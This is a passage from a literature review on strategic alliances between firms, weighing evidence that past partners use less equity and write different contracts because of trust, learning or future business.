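If firms tend to reuse the form of their earlier alliances, results should differ across industries, because some industries used equity more than others to begin with. In Frankort and Hagedoorn's data, equity accounted for about 70% of information technology alliances in the 1970s and 35% in the 1980s. Colombo studied the alliances of large information technology firms between 1983 and 1986, when many of their past ties would have been joint ventures. If these firms reused that form, past partners would use more equity, as Colombo found.

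In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, only about 22% of alliances used equity in the 1980s and 13% in the 1990s. Most past ties were contracts, so partners who repeated the form of their earlier alliances would use less equity, as Santoro and McGill, and Filson and Morales, found. Repetition is a weaker explanation for the results of Phene and Tallman, who found no clear effect of past ties in the same industry.

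Repetition alone is also unlikely to explain Gulati's result. Roughly 37% of the biopharmaceutical, new materials and automobile alliances that Frankort and Hagedoorn recorded in the 1970s and 1980s involved equity. With that mix, their estimates imply that a prior tie would lower the probability of equity by less than one percentage point, an effect that a study of 2,400 alliances would probably not detect. This comparison is rough because the two databases differ and the estimates are averages over fifty years.

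Repeat alliances may also use less equity simply because they come later. Equity was the usual choice until the end of the 1970s, but its share of new alliances stayed below 30% from 1990 and below 10% from 2001. If pairs of firms formed their first alliance in a year when 40% of all alliances used equity, and their second in a year when only 15% did, the repeat alliances would involve far less equity even if the partners had learned nothing about each other. Researchers therefore have to compare repeat alliances with those that strangers formed at about the same time.

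Frankort and Hagedoorn found little sign that equity declined because firms came to know their partners better. An alliance in 2000–2006 was 62 percentage points less likely to involve equity than a similar one before 1970, without controls for the firms' history. Controlling for past ties, general alliance experience, earlier use of equity and location reduced the gap only to 53 points. Frankort and Hagedoorn suspect that legal changes played a part. Patent protection improved, and competition authorities became more tolerant of joint research outside traditional joint ventures. Firms may also have copied each other.

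### When the partners already share ownership

An existing joint venture might make a new one unnecessary. Suppose two companies jointly own a display manufacturer and want to develop a sensor. They could give the work to the manufacturer, in which case a database might not record a new alliance. Or they could sign a separate contract, knowing that cheating would also put the manufacturer at risk. A database would then show two past partners using no equity, even though shared ownership still protected them.

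García Canal and colleagues found that pairs of firms with a past joint venture were more likely to form another, as did Frankort and Hagedoorn. If most firms reused their existing ventures instead, these pairs would be less likely to form new ones. Some firms may still reuse theirs, but there can't be enough of them to outweigh the tendency to form new ventures.

The idea is more plausible for minority stakes. A drug company that bought shares in a biotechnology firm as part of their first deal may still own them at the time of the second. If so, it has no need to buy more, and the second deal looks like a plain contract. This could account for some of the difference that Filson and Morales found, since their measure was not limited to joint ventures. Checking this would require records of what each firm still owned when it signed the later deal.

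### Firms choose their partners and their projects

García Canal and colleagues point out that the argument from trust assumes the earlier alliances went well. This is reasonable, because a firm would rarely return to a partner that had behaved badly. But for the same reason, the repeat alliances in the databases are mainly between firms whose first alliance was at least tolerable. If these firms use less equity, that would not show that any two firms could safely drop it after working together once.

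Firms may also save their riskiest projects for partners they know. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal cite studies in which firms preferred familiar partners when markets were uncertain, when the work required a large technological commitment, or when they were attempting a radical innovation. Such projects are more likely to need equity, so this preference could hide any reduction in equity use that comes from trust.

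Suppose strangers use equity for 20% of routine projects and 60% of radical ones, and past partners use it half as often for each. If a quarter of strangers' projects are radical, they use equity 30% of the time overall. If three quarters of past partners' projects are radical, they use it 25% of the time, only five percentage points less than strangers. If all of past partners' projects are radical, they use it 30% of the time, as often as strangers. A study that did not measure how radical the projects were would then find no effect, although familiarity had halved the use of equity for both kinds of project.

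The choice of projects can also make trust seem to have an effect that it does not have. *Managing Alliance Portfolio Interdependencies for Innovation* (Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan, 2026) studies 609 research alliances that 138 US-listed biotechnology firms formed between 1996 and 2000. It opens with two alliances that looked alike, in which Interneuron Pharmaceuticals and Vertex Pharmaceuticals each joined a partner it had not worked with before to develop and sell synthetic compounds. In each alliance, the two partners together had made about twenty contractual agreements with other firms and formed no joint ventures. Yet Interneuron signed a contract and Vertex formed a joint venture.

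The proposed explanation is that the two firms' other alliances differed. Interneuron already had access to similar technology through existing partners, who might have feared that a new joint venture would distract Interneuron or leak their knowledge. Vertex's existing alliances covered technologies that complemented the new one, so closer cooperation promised larger gains. Across the sample, each additional type of similar technology that a firm already obtained through other alliances cut the odds of a joint venture by 48%, while each additional complementary type raised them by 79%.

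A firm that returns to a recent partner will often be seeking technology it already has access to through that partner. The new alliance would then be more likely to rest on a contract, but because of concern for other partners rather than trust in this one. Frankort and colleagues included prior ties and the similarity of technologies as separate factors. If a study leaves out similarity, its estimate of the effect of prior ties may include the effect of similarity.

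### What the databases leave out

A database can only show prior ties that began after its records did. According to García Canal and colleagues, the Securities Data Company database covers alliances systematically only from 1988, which is one reason they excluded alliances from the 1980s. Two firms that worked together in 1984 might appear to be strangers when they formed an alliance in 1992. Such errors tend to shrink the measured difference in equity use between past partners and strangers. Suppose strangers use equity 40% of the time and past partners 30%, but a third of the apparent strangers are really past partners. The apparent strangers would use equity about 37% of the time, and the measured difference would fall from 10 points to less than 7.

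Researchers also disagree on how far back to look for earlier alliances. Frankort and Hagedoorn counted all earlier alliances in their records, but Frankort and colleagues counted only those from the previous five years. Two firms that last formed an alliance seven years ago would therefore count as past partners only in the first study.

The five-year limit is also a problem because biotechnology alliances last nearly five years on average. Many alliances that researchers count as prior ties may therefore be concurrent ties, which can deter cheating in a way that finished alliances cannot. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know when each alliance ended, but databases often lack this information. One database that Frankort and colleagues consulted gave a planned duration for only about 7% of its biopharmaceutical alliances in the 1990s.

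A count of ties between two firms also leaves out what they can learn about each other through other firms. If Firm A and Firm B have never worked together but both have had long alliances with Firm C, each can ask C about the other, and each risks its reputation with C if it cheats. Frankort and colleagues cite Robinson and Stuart's 2007 work for the idea that an experienced firm can damage the reputation of a partner that takes advantage of it. A and B might then need little equity in their first alliance. Counting them as strangers makes strangers as a group look more trusting, which again shrinks any difference between strangers and past partners.

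### Trust between nations

One way around these problems is to measure trust separately from the firms' own history. *In country we trust?* (Kwon, Haleblian and Hagedoorn, 2016) did this for 755 international research alliances formed from 1970 to 2000 between firms from 12 Western European countries. It used surveys that asked citizens of each country how much they trusted people from each of the others, on a scale from 1 (no trust at all) to 4 (a lot of trust). It then subtracted each country's average trust in foreigners, to separate trust in a particular country from a general tendency to trust.

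In the survey, people in other countries trusted Danes the most and Italians the least. Two countries did not always trust each other equally. The Dutch gave Belgians an average score of 3.18, but Belgians gave the Dutch 2.9. Kwon and colleagues therefore recorded two scores for each alliance, one for each firm's country.

Firms used less equity where trust was higher. An increase of one standard deviation (0.26 points on the survey scale) in the score of the less trusting side cut the odds of a joint venture by 18%. An alliance that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being a joint venture would then have a chance of about 45%. The result held after Kwon and colleagues controlled for differences in wealth, law, culture, religion, language and distance, and for fixed characteristics of each country.

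National trust had no significant effect on who allied with whom when the actual alliances were compared with 57,727 that firms could have formed. This comparison tested whether the choice of partners could explain the result, since the alliances that formed would be an unusual group if firms avoided countries they distrusted. The effect of national trust on equity also remained after a correction for selection. Prior ties do affect the choice of partner, so there is no similar reassurance about their effect on equity.

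The effect of national trust was strongest when two firms had not worked together before, and it weakened as they formed more alliances. It was also weaker when both firms belonged to the same cluster of closely connected firms. This suggests that managers rely on national reputation mainly when they know little else about a partner.

The study is good evidence that expectations about a partner's conduct affect the use of equity, but weaker evidence that relational trust explains what past partners do. A French manager can trust Danes in general without having any relationship with a Danish company or obligation to it. The study also relies on surveys of the public, so its conclusions depend on the assumption that managers share their compatriots' views. National trust mattered less as firms gained experience of each other, which is consistent with firms updating their beliefs as they learn.

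### Why a count cannot tell trust from information

Gulati treated past alliances as a sign of trust, while Frankort and colleagues describe their count of repeated ties as a proxy for "possible trust and routines", which leaves open what the count measures.

Suppose two chip designers have completed three alliances together and now sign a contract without equity. Their managers may feel bound to be fair, expect further projects, or have learned how the other firm works, but the database entry would be the same in each case: three prior alliances and no equity. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the relationship between prior alliances and equity use, but it would not show which explanation was right.

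Alliance databases rarely contain any of the facts a researcher would need to separate the explanations: whether the same managers were still in place, whether either firm was about to leave the market, and whether the earlier alliance had given the partner a real chance to cheat.

Even if a shared past produces trust, that trust may not rise steadily with each alliance. Gulati and Sytch studied the suppliers of two American car manufacturers and found that history affected trust unevenly, with a period of ambivalence early in the relationship. Two firms on their second alliance might therefore trust each other no more than strangers do, while a pair on its tenth might trust each other a great deal. A study that records only whether the firms had allied before would group both pairs together.

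## Evidence from contract texts on whether past partners write looser contracts

Gulati found that past partners used less equity, but this does not show how detailed their contracts were. Firms usually keep contracts confidential, so some researchers have used those that US-listed companies must file with the securities regulator. Others have gained access to one company's files or asked managers which clauses their contracts contain. Most of these studies found that past partners' contracts are at least as detailed as those of first-time partners, although one found fewer clauses on monitoring.

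### Old and new partners' contracts side by side

Ryall and Sampson began by reading individual contracts from US securities filings. Their 2002 draft compares two agreements to develop flash memory chips. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq fixed the number of employees each would put into a joint team, the price of the wafers, how often they would review progress, and what each review would cover. AMD and Fujitsu, which had a long history of alliances, promised to "fully cooperate" but did not spell out what each would contribute or when, and set no specific requirements for reviews.

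AMD and Fujitsu owned a joint venture together, and the new technology was for that venture. Their contract had no end date and required them to work at the same site where possible, which let each firm watch the other's engineers. They may have left the contract loose because they trusted each other, because they had a lot of future business to lose, or because the venture and the shared site already protected them.

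Ramtron's contract with a past partner, however, had more safeguards than its contract with a new one. Its 1997 agreement with ULVAC, the first between the two companies, named a project leader on each side, set nine months for the first phase, and required Ramtron to supply at least 50 wafers a month in the second. It had no clauses for monitoring progress or penalising poor performance. Ramtron's 1999 contract with Fujitsu, its partner since 1996, was about as detailed, but it also required quarterly reviews and let Fujitsu end the project if Ramtron missed its milestones.

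Fujitsu also signed two contracts with Ross Technology, a processor designer, dated 31 March and 1 April 1997. Under the March contract, Fujitsu could cut a payment by 10% if Ross delivered more than 30 days late, and could end the agreement after two failed attempts at a delivery. The April contract gave Ross five attempts and let it ask for a new timetable. The firms' history cannot explain the difference, because it was the same on both days. Ryall and Sampson suggest that the April project was more uncertain, or that Fujitsu's larger technical role in it mattered. Researchers therefore have to compare many contracts and account for the type of work to isolate the effect of a shared past.

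### Fifty-two joint development contracts

For their 2006 chapter, Ryall and Sampson collected more than 120 technology alliance contracts from 1991 to 2000, filed by companies in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics. They kept the 52 that involved joint development and checked each one for six kinds of detail:

- development specifications, such as tolerances
- a time frame for completing each stage
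- the number of employees to be contributed
- named people to manage or carry out the work
- the specific technologies to be contributed
- intellectual property rights over specific technologies

None of these is a penalty or a right to inspect the partner's work, so the count measures how fully the partners planned the project more than how well they protected themselves. Planning also gives some protection, though, because a firm can more easily show that its partner fell short if the contract says what the partner had to do.

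Ryall and Sampson then searched the Securities Data Company database for the firms' alliances in the previous five years. The partners had worked together before in only 14 of the 52 cases, although the average firm had formed 25 alliances in that time. They controlled for the breadth of the technology and for whether the alliance was longer than a year, included manufacturing or marketing, or involved partners from different countries.

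When finished and ongoing alliances with the same partner were counted together, firms with a shared history tended to write less detailed contracts. When the two were counted separately, firms with a finished alliance were more likely to write a detailed contract, and firms with an ongoing one were less likely to. Firms that had formed more alliances with other partners tended to write more detailed contracts.

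Firms that had finished an alliance together wrote more detailed contracts the next time. Learning explains this better than relational trust alone, which should have reduced the detail they needed. Learning also explains why firms with more alliances elsewhere wrote more detailed contracts. If a good reputation had replaced contract detail, the most experienced firms would have written less of it.

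The result for concurrent ties fits the theory of future business, but it does not rule out trust. Engineers who still work together may trust each other more than engineers whose project ended three years ago. The new contract may also be short because an existing one already covers many of the same terms, as may have happened with AMD and Fujitsu. Ariño and Reuer add that partners in an alliance that is still running may not yet have learned from it what to specify. The case against trust therefore rests mainly on the finished alliances. Even in those, trust may have made detail less necessary while learning had a larger effect by making detail easier to write, as in the earlier drafting example.

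Fourteen contracts can't support much of this. If 10 of them were detailed, for instance, the true share among past partners could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. Separating finished from ongoing alliances would leave even fewer contracts for each estimate. If the 14 pairs divided evenly, each estimate would rest on seven contracts, and reclassifying one would move the share by 14 percentage points. If many pairs had both kinds of tie, the analysis would have to rely on the few with only one to separate the two effects. The chapter also gives no method for determining that an earlier alliance had ended.

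Ryall and Sampson also found that contracts for broad technologies were less detailed, presumably because firms cannot specify work they do not yet understand. They suggest that firms may be more willing to attempt such work with a partner they know. If so, old partners' contracts could look loose when read one by one, even if old partners wrote more detail than strangers for the same kind of project. This may be why the 2002 draft, based on a few cases, leaned towards the view that informal protection replaces formal protection, while the later analysis did not.

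The sample also leaves out the loosest arrangements. Companies have to file only contracts that are material to their business, and they have some discretion over which those are. Partners who rely on a handshake, as some of Macaulay's manufacturers did, have no contract to file. If handshake deals are more common between past partners, a study of written contracts will overstate how much past partners write down.

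In *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, Ryall and Sampson (2009) returned to a sample of 52 joint development contracts from the same industries. They found that a firm's contracts were more detailed, and more likely to include penalties, when it made deals frequently, whether with the same partner or with different ones. The split between finished and ongoing alliances does not appear in the article's abstract. The 2006 chapter's finding that a concurrent tie leads to a looser contract is therefore best treated as tentative.

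The result on penalties is harder to reconcile with trust than the result on detail, because penalties deal mainly with bad conduct. Learning could still explain it. A firm cannot penalise late delivery unless the contract sets a date, so partners who get better at defining the work can also attach penalties to it more easily. Frequent dealmakers may also have better lawyers, or use their own standard clauses with every partner. Ryall and Sampson noted in 2006 that access to all of one firm's contracts would help separate such habits from the effects of experience.

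### What partners learn to write down

*Learning to Contract* (Mayer and Argyres, 2004) followed two companies in the personal computer industry over nine years. According to the summary in *Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions* (Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer, 2007), the partners ran into communication problems they had not foreseen and tried different clauses in later contracts until they found a set that worked. They developed their descriptions of the work and their plans for things that might go wrong in the same way. They learned slowly, even though both sides had strong reasons to get the contract right the first time.

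Managers told Mayer and Argyres that detailed contracts increased their trust in the other company, because each side knew what to expect. The businessmen in Macaulay's earlier study, however, saw a demand for a detailed contract as a sign of distrust. The two groups may have had different clauses in mind. Argyres and colleagues point out that a description of the work does not imply that anyone expects a breach of trust, whereas a penalty clause might. Ryall and Sampson found that firms often include terms no court would enforce, and they concluded that a contract is partly a blueprint for working together. Such a blueprint is useful even to partners who get on well.

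Argyres and colleagues examined 386 contracts, about a quarter of those signed between 1986 and 1998 by a computer services supplier they call Compustar. The contracts were usually about five pages long, and half the projects lasted seven weeks or less. Two Compustar engineers rated each contract from 1 to 7 on how fully it described the task, and recorded whether it included plans for contingencies. One contract, for example, covered the possibility that moving a customer's software to a different system might require changes to the software's structure. It required the two companies to choose a solution together and record what they changed and why.

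About 41% of the contracts had no contingency planning. Argyres and colleagues found that such planning was more common the longer Compustar had worked with the customer, after allowing for the size and difficulty of the project, among other things. They estimate that a contract with a 50% chance of including contingency planning would have a 62% to 66% chance if it were signed a year further into the relationship. Task descriptions hardly changed, as an extra year added at most about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

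The difference between the two kinds of clause makes sense if the partners were learning. A customer can describe a task fairly well before it has worked with a supplier, but it finds out what tends to go wrong only once the work is under way. According to Ariño and Reuer, an independent study of joint ventures (Luo, 2002) similarly found that partners who had cooperated before planned more fully for unexpected events but did not specify the ordinary terms of the venture in significantly more detail.

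Argyres and colleagues also tested whether learning about one kind of clause carried over to the other. When the previous contract with a customer had planned for contingencies, the next one scored about half a point higher on task detail. A more detailed task description in one contract also made contingency planning more likely in the next. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because neither result would pass the usual 5% threshold if the tests had allowed for an effect in either direction instead of only the predicted one.

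Across all its customers, Compustar's task descriptions became less detailed by about a sixth of a point a year. Argyres and colleagues suggest that buyers may have demanded less detail because the company had gained a reputation for honest dealing, or that Compustar had learned which details it could leave out. The second explanation implies that learning can shorten a contract as well as lengthen it.

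The Compustar study measures a relationship by its length in weeks, so it cannot fully separate learning from other things that grow with time. Argyres and colleagues suggest that as two companies develop shared routines, replacing each other becomes more expensive, and they may plan more carefully because they have more to lose from a dispute. The customers that stayed for years were probably also the ones whose earlier contracts had worked. Neither explanation supports the claim that familiarity makes contracts looser.

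Vanneste and Puranam (2010), in *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail*, tried to isolate the effect of learning by predicting where it would be strongest. They surveyed 788 small and medium-sized Dutch companies about contracts for buying information technology. They expected repeated dealings to teach buyers more about technical matters than legal ones, and expected buyers that could understand the technology to learn the most. The learning effect was indeed stronger for technical than for legal detail, and stronger for companies with expertise in information technology.

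The result on expertise is stronger evidence of learning than the difference between technical and legal detail. Trust could produce that difference if it led partners to leave out legal clauses while learning raised both kinds of detail equally. But trust doesn't readily explain why an expert buyer's contracts would grow more detailed than a novice's. Learning could, because a company that understands databases can use a bad experience with one to write a better specification next time, while a company that doesn't may learn only that something went wrong.

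In a 2002 study of outsourcing, Poppo and Zenger reported that prior relationships were associated with more customised contracts. Many later papers cite the study as evidence that trust and contracts are complements. According to Ariño and Reuer, it measured the contract with a single question, which asked managers how far they agreed that the contract was highly customised and had required considerable work. Past partners may learn to write a more customised contract with less work, in which case a manager might not know which half of the statement to answer. The study therefore supports the view that contracts do not become simpler, but it provides little evidence about which clauses change.

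Ariño, Reuer and colleagues (2014) argue in *Contracts, Negotiation, and Learning* that learning can also reduce the time firms spend negotiating a contract without changing how detailed it is. A comparison of contract texts would miss this effect.

### Fewer monitoring clauses in Spanish alliances

The main evidence that past partners leave something out of their contracts comes from the same Spanish survey that showed auditing rights were much more common in equity alliances. In *Contractual Complexity in Strategic Alliances*, Reuer and Ariño (2005) asked managers about alliances that Spanish firms had formed between 1986 and 1992. Managers gave usable answers for 88 alliances, reporting which of eight provisions each contract contained. The average was 3.7.

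Prior ties had no significant effect on the total number of provisions. Reuer and Ariño then used a factor analysis, a method that groups items which tend to occur together, and found two groups:

| Group | Provisions | Effect of prior ties |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regular reports on transactions; prompt notice of departures from the agreement; the right to audit records | Fewer |
| Confidentiality, exit and disputes | Confidentiality; no use of proprietary information after the alliance ends; termination; arbitration; lawsuits | No clear effect |

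The effect on monitoring remained when Reuer and Ariño measured the firms' shared history in years, or recorded only whether they had any. But only about a fifth of the pairs, roughly 18, had worked together before, so this evidence is almost as thin as Ryall and Sampson's.

Later accounts of the result differ. In the working paper, the three clauses are ways to monitor the alliance, and either trust or shared routines could make them unnecessary. The journal version, *Strategic alliance contracts* (Reuer and Ariño, 2007), describes the two groups of clauses as serving coordination and enforcement. A later paper, *Contracting and Governance in Alliances*, describes coordination clauses as less stringent, informational provisions about the use of resources. Ariño and Reuer's 2004 review had already attributed the result to routines and treated it as evidence against trust. The same review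 lists prior ties among the determinants of a contract's complexity and cites this study, which found no effect on overall complexity.

The label matters because it suggests a cause. Two firms with established routines may not need to promise prompt notice of every departure from the plan, since they know each other's procedures and their staff will mention it anyway. But audits can catch a partner that misstates its costs, so firms that give them up may well do so because they trust each other. Reuer and Ariño's statistical result combines the notice and audit clauses in a single score, so it cannot show which of them past partners dropped.

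The review argues against trust as an explanation because trust should also have reduced the clauses on confidentiality, termination and disputes. This is a reasonable point, but past partners can easily keep those clauses. Ryall and Sampson observed in 2002 that firms with several alliances together used identical standard terms in each contract. A company that fully trusts its partner might still copy the old arbitration clause because removing it would require a conversation.

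Counting provisions also misses how much each one contains. Reuer and Ariño mention a contract with seventeen pages on termination, which would receive the same score for that provision as a contract with one sentence on it. Past partners could therefore have written much longer or shorter termination clauses than strangers without affecting the result.

The survey also tested the theory of future business by comparing alliances with and without a fixed end date. About half had one, and as the theory predicts, these contained more clauses on confidentiality, exit and disputes than open-ended alliances did. However, problems are also easier to foresee over five years than over an indefinite period, so the difference could arise because the clauses take less effort to write. Alliances with an end date had fewer monitoring clauses, which the theory does not obviously predict. Reuer and Ariño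 suggest that partners in a short alliance expect to make fewer adjustments.

### Payment terms in offshore drilling

Corts and Singh (2004) studied a different feature of contracts, how oil companies pay drilling contractors. If the company pays by the day, it bears the cost of delays, and the driller gains little by finishing early. If it pays a fixed price for the completed well, the driller bears that cost and has a strong reason to work fast. Corts and Singh found that oil companies were less likely to use fixed prices with drillers they dealt with more often. The prospect of more work seems to have partly replaced the incentive that a fixed price provides.

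This is evidence of substitution in the strength of incentives rather than the amount of detail. A contract with a daily rate could still contain a hundred pages of technical specifications. Drilling companies also compete for a stream of similar jobs from the same customers, so the threat of losing future work is unusually clear. Partners in a research alliance may not know whether there will be another project, or whether poor results were the other side's fault.

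### Clauses that change after signing

Past partners might sign a loose contract and add to it later. Xing, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Contract Detail and Prior Ties on Contract Change*, examined this in 115 joint ventures between Chinese and foreign companies. They asked directors and senior managers which of the same eight provisions the original agreement contained, and whether the partners had since added, strengthened, weakened or removed each one.

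The number of earlier collaborations between partners was uncorrelated with how fully their original contract specified the venture's set-up, management, dispute procedures and termination. However, only about 16 of the ventures joined partners with no earlier collaboration, so the study mostly compares pairs with a short history to pairs with a longer one.

The partners changed the contract in 87% of the ventures, and those with more prior ties changed more of it. Each additional prior tie was associated with about 6% more clauses added or strengthened and 9% more weakened or removed. Ventures that changed their contracts strengthened about 2.5 provisions on average and weakened about 1.2, so one more prior tie would mean roughly 0.15 more clauses strengthened and 0.11 more weakened. The extra changes therefore tightened contracts only slightly more often than they loosened them.

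The pattern was clearer for the provisions on confidentiality, exit and disputes. Each additional prior tie was associated with 7% more of these clauses being added or strengthened, but had no significant effect on changes to the monitoring provisions. Growing trust alone does not easily explain this, because partners who trusted each other more could have adjusted informally and left the contract unchanged, as many of Macaulay's businessmen would have done.

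Xing and colleagues see the changes as a way to record what the partners have learned. An updated contract helps new managers who were not there when the partners agreed to a change, and the firms can use it as a template for their next alliance. Past partners may also find it easier to reopen a contract without giving offence. Ariño and Reuer cite an earlier study by Reuer, Zollo and Singh that also found firms were more likely to alter their contracts if they had worked together before.

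Xing and colleagues do not claim that prior ties caused the changes. The ventures were about 13 years old on average, and China's economy and laws had changed a great deal in that time. The managers also reported from memory, although 71% of them had taken part in the original negotiations. Ventures between partners with a long history may have needed more adjustment for reasons unrelated to trust or learning.

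### Which clauses become looser

Past partners do not consistently write looser contracts. They may rely less on monitoring clauses and strong financial incentives, but the evidence suggests that their contracts contain more technical detail and contingency planning.

| Kind of term | Past or frequent partners compared with others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plans and specifications | Usually more detail, but no change in Compustar's task descriptions | Ryall and Sampson; Vanneste and Puranam; Argyres and colleagues |
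| Contingency planning | More | Argyres and colleagues; Luo |
| Monitoring | Fewer clauses | Reuer and Ariño |
| Confidentiality, exit and disputes | No clear difference at signing, more strengthening later | Reuer and Ariño; Xing and colleagues |
| Penalties | More likely | Ryall and Sampson |
| Fixed-price payment | Less likely | Corts and Singh |

The result on contingency planning has the strongest support, because it comes from a large set of actual contracts and a separate study of joint ventures found the same thing. The result on monitoring is based on about 18 pairs of Spanish firms and their partners. It also doesn't fit well with the case of Ramtron and Fujitsu, which added quarterly reviews after several alliances together.

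Ariño and Reuer point out that such findings are compatible with past partners using less equity. A firm that has worked with its partner before may decide it does not need a joint board because it knows which problems to expect and can write a contract that deals with them.

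## Surveys, interviews and experiments that measure trust directly

Alliance databases and contract texts do not show what the people in one firm expect of another. A firm may leave out an audit clause because it trusts its partner or because nobody thought of including one. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask managers or watch how people behave in an experiment. Their studies suggest that trust affects how firms organise their dealings. But trust is only loosely connected to how long two firms have worked together, which is a problem for any study that uses a shared past to measure trust.

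### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Gulati and Sytch asked buyers at Ford and Chrysler to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with six statements about a supplier, and averaged the ratings. They reversed the scores for negative statements so that a higher number always meant more trust. The loading in the table shows how closely the answers to each statement tracked the trust that all six measure, with 1 being the closest possible.

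| Statement about the supplier, paraphrased | Loading |
|---|---|
| We cannot fully rely on it to keep its promises (reversed) | 0.79 |
| It may take opportunities to profit at our expense (reversed) | 0.70 |
| It has always negotiated even-handedly | 0.57 |
| We hesitate to deal with it when specifications are vague (reversed) | 0.55 |
| We trust it to treat us fairly | 0.40 |
| We trust it to keep our information confidential | 0.35 |

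For a research alliance, confidentiality may be the most important of these, but it has the weakest connection with the others. Its loading of 0.35 means that the common factor accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the answers about confidentiality. A supplier could therefore score well overall even if the buyer would not want to show it a secret design. The statement about vague specifications comes close to measuring whether the buyer would accept a loose contract, so a study that used this score to predict contractual detail would find some connection simply because the two measures overlap.

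None of the statements covers why the buyer expects good conduct, so a buyer who thinks the supplier is honourable could give the same answers as one who thinks it fears losing orders. Gulati and Sytch acknowledge that they separated calculative from non-calculative trust only in their theory. Other researchers have measured the two separately. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that both improve performance but in different ways, with calculative trust working through information exchange and uncertainty.

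The six statements are also mostly about integrity rather than competence. Connelly and colleagues (2015) concluded from a meta-analysis that a firm can make its relationships more efficient by performing competently, but can do even better if its partners believe it has integrity.

A low trust score does not necessarily mean that a firm expects to be cheated. Sako and Helper (1996) surveyed just over 1,000 car-parts suppliers in Japan and the United States and found that the factors that predict trust differ from those that predict opportunism. *Trust and distrust in interorganisational relations* developed separate questionnaires for trust and distrust and found that the two were correlated but distinct, and that distrust varied among both high-trust and low-trust respondents. A company might therefore rely on a partner's promises and still want a board seat because it suspects that the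 partner wants to take its technology.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In Gulati and Sytch's survey, one buyer answered for the whole car manufacturer. That buyer might be happy with a supplier's prices and deliveries while the manufacturer's engineers worried that the supplier was showing their drawings to a competitor. Gulati and Sytch did not survey the suppliers, so they had to assume that trust was about equal on both sides. This is a serious gap for research on equity, since the partner with more technology to lose may be the one that insists on a joint venture. When the same manager rates both trust and how well the relationship is going, a recent success or quarrel may affect both ratings and make trust look more beneficial than it is.

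### Trust and the length of a relationship

Gulati and Sytch began with a list of 120 car components and asked the buyer responsible for each one at each company about its two largest suppliers. About 55% of the buyers replied. Removing parts made in-house and incomplete answers left 143 relationships with 109 suppliers. The average trust score was 4.9.

None of three measures of time had a significant effect on trust, though the researchers had expected trust to rise with time. The measures were how many years the two companies had done business, how many years the supplier had made that component, and how many months the current buyer had dealt with the supplier's sales representative.

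Gulati and Sytch then looked for a delayed effect by testing possible turning points within the first five years. They found none for the companies' history, but found one at 25 months for the two individuals. They argue that before that point, people are still testing each other and have little evidence to judge by. After it, time together begins to build trust.

The estimates are less encouraging than this summary suggests. The large positive coefficient that Gulati and Sytch emphasise measures the change in trend at 25 months. The later trend is the sum of that coefficient and the earlier trend, which was negative. The table shows what the two together imply.

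| Time the buyer and representative had dealt with each other | Trust compared with six months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | −0.3 points |
| 25 months | −0.6 points |
| 50 months | −0.4 points |
| 72 months | −0.3 points |

On these figures, a pair that had known each other for six years would still trust each other slightly less than a pair that had met six months earlier. The early decline narrowly misses statistical significance, so trust may have been flat at first. Trying many possible turning points also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that the trend in trust changes after about two years than that old contacts trust each other more than new ones.

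The survey was unlikely to find an early turning point in trust between the companies themselves, because only nine of the 143 relationships were less than five years old. Gulati and Sytch suggest that trust may level off once companies know each other well. They also cite studies that put the threshold at other points. In one, managers of French engineering firms said it took one to three years to judge a subcontractor, while another found that trust rose sharply after five years.

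The link between trust and time together depended on how similar the two companies were. Gulati and Sytch compared companies on how flexible, formal and bureaucratic they were. Doubling the time the buyer and representative had known each other was associated with about 0.16 points more trust when their companies were one standard deviation more alike than average, and about 0.26 points less when they were one standard deviation less alike. The similarity measure was not very reliable, but the finding suggests that a long acquaintance can also confirm that two companies are hard to reconcile.

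The most consistent predictor of trust was whether the buyer had satisfactory alternative suppliers. Each extra point on that scale was associated with about 0.2 points more trust. Gulati and Sytch take this to mean that companies value trust more under competition, and that a supplier with a captive customer is tempted to exploit that customer. The second explanation is calculative, because a supplier that can be replaced has more to lose by cheating. However, trust was no higher where the manufacturer had informally committed itself to buying from the supplier in future. This result may not count against the theory of future business, which depends on the supplier believing that it would lose the orders if it cheated. A firm commitment could weaken that belief.

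The weak effect of time also appears outside the car industry. Vanneste, Puranam and Kretschmer (2014), in *Trust Over Time in Exchange Relationships*, combined 39 studies and found that the average correlation between trust and the length of a relationship was positive but small, and that it varied considerably between studies. By the usual convention, a small correlation is about 0.1. At that level, differences in length would account for 1% of the differences in trust, and someone who always guessed that the older of two relationships had more trust would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

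Vanneste and colleagues propose four processes that could produce such a mixed record:

- **Correcting a first impression.** Firms that started out too suspicious come to trust their partner more, while those that started out too optimistic come to trust it less.
- **A change in what the relationship is worth.** A partner with more future business to lose is safer to rely on, and one with less is riskier.
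- **Identification.** People on both sides begin to see themselves as a group with shared interests.
- **Selection.** Firms that distrust each other part, so the relationships that survive have more trust on average.

The first three correspond roughly to learning, future business and relational trust. Only the last should reliably raise trust over time, which helps explain why the average effect is small. Selection can raise the average even if nobody's trust changes. Suppose 50 pairs score 6 and 50 score 4, for an average of 5. If 25 of the low-scoring pairs split up, the average among the rest rises to 5.3.

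Most database studies count earlier alliances rather than measure their length, and the two can differ. Two firms might complete five short projects in the time that another pair spends on one. Still, there is no obvious reason why the number of alliances would be a far better guide to trust than the years spent on them. If it is not, the many database studies that failed to find less equity among past partners are weak evidence on whether trust reduces the use of equity, because they may have compared firms that trusted their partners about equally.

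### Trust and the choice to make, ally or buy

A better test is to measure trust and see which arrangement firms choose. Gulati and Nickerson (2008) did this in *Interorganizational Trust, Governance Choice, and Exchange Performance* for 222 arrangements that two car assemblers used to obtain components. An assembler could make the part itself, form an alliance with a supplier, or buy the part, listed here from the most formal and costly arrangement to the least.

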